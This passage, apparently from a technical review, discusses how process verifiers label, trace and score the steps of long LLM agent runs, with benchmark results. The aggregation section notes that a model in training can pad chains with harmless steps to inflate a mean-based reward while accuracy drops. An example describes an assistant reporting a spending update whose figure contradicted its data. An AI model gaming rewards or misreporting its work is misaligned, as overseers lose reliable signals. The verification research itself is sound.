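| Search query | It is likely to find something the run needs and doesn't yet have | The relevance of its results; a comparison with other queries |
| Retrieved passage | The text matches its source and bears on the question, and the set of passages omits nothing important | A program that compares it with the source; a relevance judgement; a second search for omissions |
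| Extracted record | Every field agrees with the passage, and no entry is missing | A program that matches quoted text; a second, independent extraction |
| Code | It does what the task requires on every permitted input | Tests, a type checker, a review of untested cases |
| Summary | The source supports every claim, and the summary keeps what later steps need | A claim-by-claim comparison with the source; questions that a reader should be able to answer from it |
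| Draft | It fits the brief, agrees with itself and supports its claims | Citation checks, a rubric, a reader |

Several of these standards include completeness, which is hard to judge from the artefact alone. The five paragraphs from the first drowning call may all be genuine and relevant, but a reader couldn't tell from them that a sixth is missing. Programs can check quotations and run tests, but as Xu and colleagues stress, passing a check establishes only the property it tests. For example, a quotation can be exact but irrelevant.

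Plans and queries assert very little. "Search the paper for 'control group'" is neither true nor false. It is useful if the agent doesn't yet know the trial's arms, but not if the agent ran the same search two steps earlier. A plan may rest on a false assumption, for instance that a trial registry lists the arms. A verifier can check that assumption, but a plan can be bad even if its assumptions are true.

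*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) takes this view of agents' actions in general. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often press "back" and lose almost nothing. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, a necessary step that looks like a move away from the goal. *AgentPRM* therefore judges an action by two quantities, called promise and progress.

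Promise, written Q, is the probability that the run will succeed once the agent has taken the action. Progress is the change that the action made to that probability. In their setting, where each action has a fixed effect and the only reward comes at the end, progress at step t is

Aₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁

Suppose the drowning agent has a 0.50 chance of success before it searches for "control group" and a 0.75 chance afterwards. The search has a promise of 0.75 and a progress of 0.25. If the agent repeats the search needlessly, promise stays at 0.75 but progress is zero. A verifier that scored only promise would rate the repetition as highly as the search that found the paragraphs. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) had already made this objection for single-prompt chains, where the probability of success after a step depends on both the step and the position it started from. Xi and colleagues train their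 verifier to predict both promise and progress.

Rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd* roughly measure the chance of reaching a correct answer from a given step, which made them a doubtful guide to whether a line of algebra was valid. For a search query, that chance is much closer to what a developer wants to know, though it still depends on which model continues the run. It is the wrong standard for an extracted record, because an agent that invents the dog bite video without reading the paper may raise its chance of a correct answer.

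An action can also be wrong because the agent took it too soon. Mazaheri and Mazaheri list six things an agent might properly do at any point: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. If a user asks an agent to delete a billing profile, deleting the right profile may still be a mistake because the agent should have asked for confirmation first. If the user says "reschedule the meeting" and two meetings match, the agent should ask which one. If it guesses correctly instead, it will complete the task, and a verifier that only estimates success will approve the guess.

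### Exploration, commitment and recovery

A sensible search that finds nothing doesn't fit well into a two-label scheme, so Fan and colleagues use three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no effect, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. In the drowning example, the agent's search for "placebo" would probably get 0 and its search for "control group" +1. If it kept repeating the first search unchanged, the repetitions would get −1. Opening a valid web address that returns a "page not found" error also gets 0, because the agent couldn't have known that would happen. PRM800K had a neutral label too, but Fan and colleagues use theirs mainly to avoid penalizing exploration.

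Wang and colleagues use two labels, and count a span as an error only if the agent relies on an unsupported or mistaken judgement in a way that affects the answer. Failed searches and tentative hypotheses don't count. They found errors in only 2.9% of retrieval spans, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote up the answer. Searching is less risky than deciding, but the definition also helps explain the gap because it excludes most of what goes wrong in a search.

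It can be hard to tell a hypothesis from a commitment. In one annotated run, an agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions. It named the 2021 UK Championship final as a likely candidate before checking the conditions, and annotators marked that span as the first error. Later the agent made a plain mistake when it used the winner's career dates to satisfy a condition about the loser. A reader could reasonably argue that "likely candidate" was still a hypothesis and that the first error came later.

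Datasets also differ in how they treat the steps after an error. ProcessBench leaves them unlabelled. Fan and colleagues use a rule called error propagation, under which every later step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to something that doesn't rely on it. If the agent in the drowning example extracts only one trial arm, that step gets −1, and so does its conclusion that there was no placebo. If it then looks up the number of participants for a separate part of the question, the −1 no longer carries over.

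This is more precise than marking every step after an error as wrong, but the labeller has to know which steps depend on which. It also means that −1 can mark either a step that introduced an error or a sound step that relied on an earlier one. The step that concluded "no placebo" was sound given the list it received. A developer repairing the system should fix the extraction and leave that step alone, but can't tell this from the labels because both steps are marked −1.

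The schemes treat recovered mistakes so differently that an error rate from one of these papers can't be compared with an error rate from another. Suppose the agent lists one arm, rereads the paragraphs and adds the second. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, the first list gets −1 and the correction gets +1. Wang and colleagues wouldn't label a recovered mistake as an error by itself. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, the corrected list can earn credit, but the earlier failed check stays on record and the run no longer counts as self-consistent.

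### How AgentProcessBench was built

AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. The runs come from 200 tasks, taken in equal numbers from four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require several Wikipedia articles. GAIA research tasks require web searches and files. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, and τ²-Bench simulates conversations with customers under a company's policies. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to GPT-5, attempted every task.

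| Source of tasks | Steps per run (failed / successful) | Share of steps labelled +1 (failed / successful) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 / 2.7 | 25.5% / 82.3% |
| GAIA | 7.8 / 4.0 | 27.1% / 80.9% |
| BFCL | 9.6 / 11.5 | 64.3% / 91.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 / 12.6 | 47.3% / 89.3% |

Two people labelled each run independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. All the annotators had a computer science degree and at least a year of experience with language models. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.767. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, since most steps in the set are correct.

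Pilot studies showed that people found the harder tasks confusing, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The suggestions could have biased the annotators, but the final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators didn't simply copy them. When a separate group relabeled 100 randomly chosen runs without the suggestions, their labels agreed with the original ones on 84.06% of steps.

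Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little systematic bias. That is plausible, but the test can't really distinguish help from bias. Agreement fell by five points without the suggestions, as one would expect if people make more mistakes unaided or if the suggestions had mildly anchored the original labels. It would help to know whether the original labels matched the models' suggestions where the two groups disagreed.

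The instructions also conflict, at least in the prompt for the model evaluators. Evaluators are told to judge each step only on the information available at the time. But they may give a 0 to a false statement that nothing later relies on, which they can know only by reading ahead.

### Results for 20 models

Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the complete runs and asked them to label every step. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the model's label matched the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model's first −1 fell on the same step as the annotators', or in which it correctly gave no −1. Some of the results follow.

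| Evaluator | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

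The step accuracies are less impressive than they look. The dataset's proportions imply that roughly 63% of all steps are labeled +1, so an evaluator that always answered +1 would score about 63%. Eight of the 20 models scored lower. The winner was a Gemini model, and no Gemini model supplied any of the suggested labels, so its score did not benefit directly from them.

Nearly every model was less accurate at finding the first error than at judging individual steps. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by about 11 to 22.

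Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of the best proprietary model and the best open one. Both were biased towards +1, the open model more strongly. Both also did worst on neutral steps, which they sometimes labelled as errors and often as progress. A third search on the same topic, for example, might be thorough, harmless or a waste of time, and often only later steps show whether the agent used what it found. Models also sometimes marked good steps as wrong because they applied a rule too strictly or applied one that didn't exist.

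Reinforcement learning on 800 of the runs raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task appears in five runs, so some of that gain could come from familiarity with the tasks, unless the split kept all runs of a task together.

*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) later adopted the same three labels and the propagation rule for its own runs. Of the judges it tested, GPT-5.5 agreed best with human labels, and smaller models were not yet adequate.

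### Does it help to mark dependent steps as wrong?

Fan and colleagues tested the propagation rule by using step labels to choose among eight candidate runs for each GAIA task. An evaluator first picked out the runs it expected to have succeeded, then used its step labels to choose among them. The researchers did this once with the propagation rule and once with each step judged on its own.

| Evaluator | With propagation | Without |
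|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |

Propagation amplifies the effect of an error label, whether the label is right or wrong, as two drowning runs show. Run A misses a paragraph, then extracts and concludes correctly from what it has. Run B starts with a fruitless search, then finds the right paragraphs and reaches a sound conclusion. Judged step by step, A gets −1, +1, +1 and B gets 0, +1, +1, so both have two good steps out of three. With propagation, A becomes −1, −1, −1 and B stays the same, so the evaluator picks B. But if the evaluator wrongly marks B's fruitless search as an error and treats the later steps as dependent on it, B also falls to −1, −1, −1.

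Fan and colleagues accordingly suggest that the rule helps evaluators that can reliably follow an error through a run. This fits the mechanism, but there is little evidence for it. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 53 tasks. On that basis, the DeepSeek thinking model lost seven tasks when the rule was dropped and Gemini lost three, while the other DeepSeek model gained two, which could easily be noise. The two DeepSeek evaluators also labelled GAIA steps about equally well in the main test (60.2% for the thinking version and 61.8% for the other), so their step accuracy is no evidence that either is better at following errors through a run.

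### Why weak agents can have a high share of correct steps

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks of the five models that produced the runs, but its share of correct steps was higher than one would expect from its success rate. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before making more errors.

Suppose two agents make their first mistake at step 3 of a task that neither will solve. One stops after step 4, so two of its four steps are correct, or 50%. The other keeps trying until step 12 without correcting the mistake, so only two of its twelve steps are correct, or 17%. The second agent was no worse through step 4, and it had a chance to recover after that. The propagation rule widens the gap because every further step built on the mistake counts against the agent that kept going.

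The rules of a benchmark can have a similar effect. BFCL ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, and Fan and colleagues say this is why its failed runs are shorter than its successful ones. In those failed runs, 64.3% of steps are correct, more than twice the share in failed GAIA runs. The stopping rule probably explains only part of the gap, because the tasks differ too.

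A reader can therefore learn little about an agent from its share of correct steps without also knowing how often it succeeded and how long its runs were. Counting the correct steps instead favours long runs. When Fan and colleagues used step labels alone to choose between the GAIA runs, picking the run with the highest share of +1 steps beat picking the one with the most +1 steps for all five evaluators they tried. Combining step labels with a prediction of the outcome also beat using the prediction alone for all five, by between one and eight of the 53 tasks.

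## What the verifier can see of a long run

A verifier of the algebra solution has everything it needs in the text. The evaluators in AgentProcessBench had nearly everything they needed, because they received complete runs, which averaged between eight and nine steps. In longer processes, a step often depends on something the verifier doesn't have.

### Four ways to lose context

Each call in a run has its own context. When the first call in the drowning run misses the dog bite video, the third call is right to answer "no placebo" for the list it received. A verifier that has read the whole paper may blame that call for ignoring a video that was never in its prompt. The verifier needs the call's exact input to judge the call fairly, and it also needs whatever that input left out to judge whether the answer is correct.

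Calls also pass summaries to each other to save space, and a summary can lose information without containing an error. An extra call might condense the paragraphs to "participants watched a safety video", which is true of both groups. A verifier comparing this with the source would find no false statement, but the next call would have no information that there were two arms. To detect the loss, a verifier needs the original paragraphs and some information about how later calls will use the summary.

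Files, databases and web pages lie outside the text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that had to update a spending report and replied that it had done so. The saved report gave the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data that the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The error is visible only when the two figures are compared. Only the record of the assistant's actions can show whether it consulted the account before reporting the total. An agent working on the drowning question might save its list of arms to a file and read it back twenty steps later. If another agent changed the file in between, both the write and the read would look correct in the log. Verifiers that can open the files avoid part of this problem, but they normally find the final state, which may differ from the state when the agent acted.

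Finally, the trace may be too long for the verifier's context window, which is the most text a language model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the agent's searches fill the window before the verifier reaches the paragraph on dog bites, the verifier is in the same position as the third call and may reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Recording inputs as well as outputs

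Missing inputs are the easiest of these gaps to close, since the software that makes a call already has the full prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much recording these inputs helps. They placed a small program between three agent systems and their language models that copied every request and response without changing the agents. The systems were Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and a fixed team; and SWE-Agent, a single agent for software work. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, consists of the 220 runs that failed, out of 380.

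For each step, the log contains the complete input, the output, and any tool call with its arguments, result and status. A separate part describes the system: the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code that connects them. In the failed drowning run, a log of outputs alone would show five paragraphs, one arm and the answer "no placebo", which are all consistent with each other. The inputs also show the paper that the first call received, where a reader can find the dog bite video, and whether the second call received all five paragraphs or a shortened version.

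Three people who had built such systems labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became inevitable, which is one of several ways to define the failing step. Before they discussed uncertain cases, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o find the same agent and step, with the task's correct answer or test results available. They tried this both with the whole trace in a single prompt and with the model able to look over all the outputs and open individual steps as needed.

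| What the model received | Agent, single prompt | Step, single prompt | Agent, opening steps | Step, opening steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy by 76% for steps and 22% for agents, and conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information. Those gains are relative, and in percentage points they are almost the same, 13 for steps and 12 for agents. Inputs clearly matter by either measure. The outputs-only scores are close to published results on Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose logs leave out the inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 failures, a developer could not reliably tell from the log what went wrong.

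Even with full traces, the model was wrong about the step in about 70% of runs. Without access to the correct answer, the version that opened individual steps was less accurate, falling to 59% for agents and 26% for steps.

Replaying part of the run raised step accuracy a little, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The system reran a task up to a suspected step, changed that step's input to steer the agent around the presumed mistake, and checked whether the problem returned in the next three steps. This method needs a working copy of the agent's environment, which a verifier of finished logs won't have.

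In Magentic-One runs, the model found 8% of the failing steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake often shows only after later steps have failed. If so, a verifier that scores each step as it arrives will miss many early mistakes, even if its log is complete.

### Judging a step by what comes after it

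PRMs usually work in exactly that way. They are built on language models that read from left to right, so the score of step 2 cannot depend on step 3. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, add a second pass in which the model receives the same steps in reverse order. The first pass scores a step from the problem and the steps before it, and the second scores it from the problem and the steps after it. The final score is

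rₜ = σₜ · forwardₜ + (1 − σₜ) · backwardₜ

where σₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that a small added network chooses for each step. If the forward score is 0.9, the backward score 0.2 and the weight 0.3, the step gets 0.41. In training, the network learned to rely more on the backward pass early in a solution and more on the forward pass towards the end, which is where each pass has the most context.

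In one of their examples, a sequence starts at 1 and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. The solution lists the next terms as 3, 7 and 15, guesses the formula 2n − 1 (the right one is 2ⁿ − 1), and then claims to prove it. The forward PRM scored the guess 1.00, the backward pass scored it 0.29, and the combined score was 0.31. Zhang and colleagues explain that, read from the left, the guess looks like a plausible conjecture awaiting proof. But the solution had already given the third term as 7, and the formula makes it 5. Because a forward verifier could already see this contradiction, the example is better evidence that this verifier is weak than that reading forwards is limiting.

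The backward pass also has a weakness: it can score a wrong line too high when the later lines follow from it. In one solution to a problem about a circle, πr²/(2πr) = 20 becomes r²/r = 20, which drops the 2. The rest of the solution follows from that error, and the backward pass gave the wrong line 0.63. The forward pass gave it 0.01, which brought the combined score down to 0.18.

Across 54 combinations of models, training objectives and test sets, the two-way PRM chose correct solutions more often than its one-way counterpart, with an average relative gain of 10.6%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 24.6 to 30.2. Averaging two separately trained forward PRMs did worse than the two-way PRM in all 12 comparisons, though one was close (39.4% against 39.8%), so running two passes doesn't explain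 the whole gain. The second pass nearly doubles the computation but adds only about 5% to the waiting time, because the two passes can run in parallel.

Later steps in an agent's run can be very informative, but a verifier that needs them cannot warn the agent before it sends an email, because those steps don't exist yet. A backward pass also cannot recover the dog bite paragraph, because the outputs don't contain it. Zhang and colleagues tested only mathematics, and even there accuracy fell sharply on solutions longer than 1,024 tokens. In one setting, it fell from 48.5% to 29.1% when the average length rose from 988 to 1,457 tokens. Some of that drop is probably because harder problems have longer solutions.

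### Traces longer than the window

A solution of 1,457 tokens is short for a reasoning model. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, noted that most openly available PRMs had short windows, of about 4,000 tokens for example, while reasoning models wrote up to 32,000. This limit describes the PRMs of 2025 and could change. Liao and colleagues worked around it by giving a PRM only the first 512 tokens of each of 64 attempts at a problem. The system then finished the 16 attempts with the best openings and took a majority vote. Accuracy stayed about the same, while the method used less than 30% of the tokens. This helps to choose between attempts, but a verifier that reads only openings cannot find an error that comes later.

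Agents' traces are much longer still. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collects 148 of them in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for logging what software does. The format divides a trace into spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. (Wang and colleagues use the same word for a longer stretch of work on one objective.) Most of the traces come from a team of research agents working on GAIA questions, and the rest from a single coding agent working on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The GAIA traces average about 287,000 tokens and the SWE-bench traces about 617,000, measured with GPT-4.1's tokenizer. The shortest trace has about 21,000 tokens and the longest 7.5 million.

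Four people experienced in software engineering and debugging found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace, so they can't have read every word of a typical SWE-bench trace. Much of a raw log is probably repetition that an experienced reader can skip, because each call's prompt tends to include earlier messages.

The annotators sorted the errors into more than 20 categories in three groups. Reasoning errors include invented facts, poor retrieval, misread tool results, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions. The first call's omission in the drowning run would count as poor retrieval. Execution errors include rate limits, missing files and wrongly configured tools. Planning and coordination errors include repeating the same call, drifting from the goal and losing track of earlier context. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions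 make up 42% of the total. That may be partly due to the constraints, such as limits on output length, that the researchers gave the coding agent to provoke mistakes.

A judge has to name each error's category and the span where it occurred. In the table, "location" scores only the spans, and "both" requires the right span and the right category. The first three rows are from Deshpande and colleagues. The fourth is from *AgentCompass* (2025), which analyses a trace in several stages. The others are from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), by Madvil, Dym and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Deepchecks.

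| Judge | GAIA, location | GAIA, both | SWE-bench, location | SWE-bench, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole trace | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| o3, whole trace | 53.5% | 9.2% | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass | 65.7% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
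| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one span at a time plus checks of the whole agent | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

In 2026, some traces were still too long for models' context windows. Madvil and colleagues had to leave out between 23% and 29% of the SWE-bench traces for the three newer models, so those models' scores cover only the traces that fit. Among traces that did fit, Deshpande and colleagues found that scores tended to fall as length rose, with a correlation of −0.38 for locating errors and about −0.30 for categorizing them. Those correlations are modest, and long traces may be harder for reasons other than their length.

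Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability. Their comparison of GPT-5.4 with itself supports this, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that the annotators had marked. Sanayei and colleagues, who report that their system beats TRAIL's judge, define it as the share of marked spans that the judge finds. A judge that flags only obvious errors can score well under the first definition and badly under the second.

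Under the first definition, 7% is also strangely low, because about 29% of all spans contain an error and a judge that flagged spans at random would be right far more often. GPT-5.4 may have detected errors but assigned them to the wrong span, or miscopied the span's identifier. It was reasonably good at identifying which kinds of error a SWE-bench trace contained, with a category score of 0.504 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.148 for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

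Inconsistent labels limit how high any judge can score. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Madvil and colleagues found that the annotators had marked the error on the tool's span in steps 4 and 5 but on the model's span in steps 6 and 7. A judge that consistently blamed the model, which wrote the arguments, would lose points on steps 4 and 5.

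### Ways to read a long trace

The simplest method is to read the whole trace, which works reasonably well if the trace fits in the context window. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one prompt with the full trace found the failing step in 28.1% of runs. Showing the model the trace one step at a time, and stopping when it picked a step, found 16.7%. This is the closest of their methods to a left-to-right PRM, and it did worst on the coding agent, at 6.8%. A binary search, which repeatedly asked which half of the remaining steps contained the failure, found only 12.9%. Reading the whole trace at once loses precision about where things happened, and repeating the reading doesn't restore it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had a model read each trace 40 times and took a majority vote, which reached 29.56% accuracy. A method that traced errors through the run did better using slightly fewer tokens.

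A verifier can instead read a run in windows of one span or a few steps. The length of the run then hardly matters, but the verifier misses anything that is visible only across windows. Madvil and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. Checks of single spans caught a malformed tool call and the invented figures, but only checks of the whole agent caught the poor retrieval and the repeated calls. In the drowning run, a verifier whose window contains only the third call would have no more information than that call had.

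A verifier that reads summaries can cover the whole run with less text. *TraceSIR* (2026), for example, condenses long traces before diagnosing them, and acknowledges that the result depends on the language models that do the condensing. Summaries lose information here just as they do when agents summarise for each other. If the summary of the first call reads "found five relevant paragraphs", nothing in it indicates that there was a sixth. Even a structured record may not be enough for a weak model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. GPT-4o never identified the exact step that failed, while always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of GAIA traces and 3% of SWE-bench traces. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so newer ones may do better.

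The last option is to start from one artefact and follow its dependencies. For the answer "no placebo", the verifier opens the third call's input and finds a list with one arm, then opens the second call and finds the five paragraphs behind that list. Chen and colleagues tested a model that worked roughly like this, opening steps as needed. It found the failing step in 30.3% of runs, only about five more runs than the single prompt. The better argument for this approach may be that the verifier reads less. Sanayei and colleagues' verifier, which fetches small pieces of the trace and the files on request, read less than half as many input tokens as the strongest competing system. *CodeTracer* (2026) organised coding agents' logs and narrowed the search, and it located failures more accurately and with fewer tokens than models that read the raw logs.

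A verifier that reads this way sees only what it requests. Sanayei and colleagues set a budget for each investigation and count any requirement still undecided at the end as unmet, so the verifier can raise a false alarm when it fails to find existing evidence in time. Omissions are even harder to find, because no link leads to them. The verifier can follow the list of arms back to the five paragraphs and confirm that the list is faithful to them, but it has to search the paper again to find the paragraph about dog bites.

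## Combining step scores as chains grow longer

Even a verifier with all the information it needs will misjudge some steps, and a longer chain makes more errors likely. To choose between candidates or stop a failing run, a system has to combine the step scores into a single verdict. Over many steps, even a small error rate per step can make that verdict useless.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a verifier wrongly flags a sound step with probability α, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. It passes all T steps of a faultless chain with probability (1 − α)ᵀ, so it flags the chain with probability

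1 − (1 − α)ᵀ

If a verifier has an independent chance α = 2% of wrongly flagging each sound step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a fully sound chain is 6% for the three lines of algebra, 18% for ten steps and 98% for 200. Keeping that chance at 5% for 200 steps requires an α of about 0.026%, or one false alarm in roughly 3,900 sound steps.

An α of 2% is not pessimistic. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on 800 solutions, mostly to competition problems, written by a model trained to reason at length. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B wrongly flagged 2.8% of the correct steps, but it was lenient, and only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs were stricter and wrongly flagged more than 60% of the correct steps.

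Real mistakes are rarely independent. A verifier that misreads a symbol may flag every line that contains it. If it flags either every step of a faultless chain or none, the rate for the chain stays at 2% whatever its length. If no two of its mistakes fall in the same chain, the rate is Tα, or 20% for ten steps. Every other pattern gives a rate between α and Tα. For example, if 200 steps form 20 independent groups of ten, and the verifier gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, it flags 33% of faultless chains. That is much lower than the 98% for independent steps, but still too high for most purposes. A developer who knows nothing about the correlations can rely on the upper limit, which requires an α of 0.025% for the same 5% at 200 steps.

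### Minimum, product and mean

The table applies four rules for combining step scores to three invented chains. The geometric mean corrects the product for chain length by taking its T-th root, where T is the number of steps.

| Chain | Minimum | Product | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sound steps, all scored 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 steps, nine at 0.99 and a faulty one at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
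| 200 steps, 199 at 0.99 and a faulty one at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.985 | 0.975 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the faultless long chain below the short chain with a fault. That ranking could be right if every step really has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, since 200 steps would then contain an error 87% of the time. But if 0.99 is simply the highest score the verifier ever gives, the product penalizes the long chain only for its length.

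The mean has the opposite problem. The fault in the third chain lowers its score by only half a point out of a hundred, and it ranks above the second chain. A model in training can exploit this by adding harmless steps. A ten-step chain with one step at 0.05 has a mean of 0.90, and 190 extra steps raise that to 0.985 without fixing the faulty one. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) reports a similar result from training models on medical questions with PRM scores as the reward. With the mean, the reward approached 1.0 while accuracy fell 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum and otherwise identical settings, accuracy improved and stayed above the starting point.

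The minimum ranks the three chains most sensibly, but it doesn't solve the false-alarm problem. If a system rejects chains whose minimum is below 0.5, one mistaken low score causes a rejection, so the formula for false alarms applies unchanged.

The choice of rule has made little difference in best-of-N tests so far. Lee and colleagues compared several rules on 16 candidates per question from each of five models. The minimum and the product came within half a point of each other in every case, and the mean was 0.3 to 2.5 points worse than the minimum. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean did slightly better, but they kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which verifies reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean and found that its gains didn't depend much on the rule. Candidates for the same question are probably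 similar in length, and most are short, so changing the rule has little effect on their ranking.

The mean is common for agents despite its weakness on long chains. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains a PRM for agents that analyse data, describes the sum or the mean as the typical way to score a run. The minimum can also rank runs wrongly. Suppose one agent starts with a fruitless search, which scores 0.30, and then does everything right. Another misses the crucial paragraph in a paper, but its verifier hasn't seen the paper and scores every step above 0.90. The minimum favours the second agent because it treats a harmless dead end like a false line in a proof.

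### Outcome and process verifiers in 14 subjects

An ORM has no step scores to combine. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues compared score-only and generative ORMs and PRMs. They trained all the verifiers under a common protocol, using PRM800K for mathematics. For the wider test they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. The training data for that test came from an earlier project and contained about 84,000 chains by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had labelled the steps after being given the correct answers.

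In mathematics, the score-only ORM with a small base model did worse than even a majority vote, but in the wider test it matched the score-only PRM. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers when each verifier picked one of 16 candidates. All the verifiers were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Majority vote | ORM, score only | PRM, score only | ORM, generative | PRM, generative |
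|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The generative ORM scored highest in every row. It also did best on graduate-level science questions, and on medical and legal questions it beat or matched the generative PRM. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is a little harsh. With 16 candidates, its average over the five rows is 65.5%, about the same as for the two score-only verifiers, though it lagged behind them with fewer candidates. The generative ORM is much slower than either score-only model, taking 0.057 seconds per chain compared with 0.0005.

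The two tests differ in their labels as well as their subjects. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, while a language model labelled those in the wider test. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the PRM800K labels, the score-only PRM was very sensitive to the noise. The ORMs in the wider test needed labels only for the final answers to multiple-choice questions, which are easy to label correctly. Bad labels, rather than length, may therefore explain part of the PRMs' disadvantage. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the score-only PRM's accuracy by only one point, but the quality of the new labels is unknown.

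### Why a product of scores drifts

Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for PRMs to struggle with long chains. Let uₜ be the true probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are, and let ûₜ be the PRM's estimate of it. They assume that a correct final step implies that every earlier step was correct. The chain's true probability of success is then the product of the uₜ, and the PRM's estimate is the product of the ûₜ. Logarithms turn both products into sums, so the error of the combined score is

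Δ = Σ (log ûₜ − log uₜ), for t = 1 to T

Each term contains some random noise, about which the theorem makes three assumptions. The noise has an average variance of at least σ² per step. Noise in steps more than k apart is uncorrelated. Within that distance the noise can partly cancel, but the covariance of two steps is never below −ρ, and σ² is greater than 2kρ. Then

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

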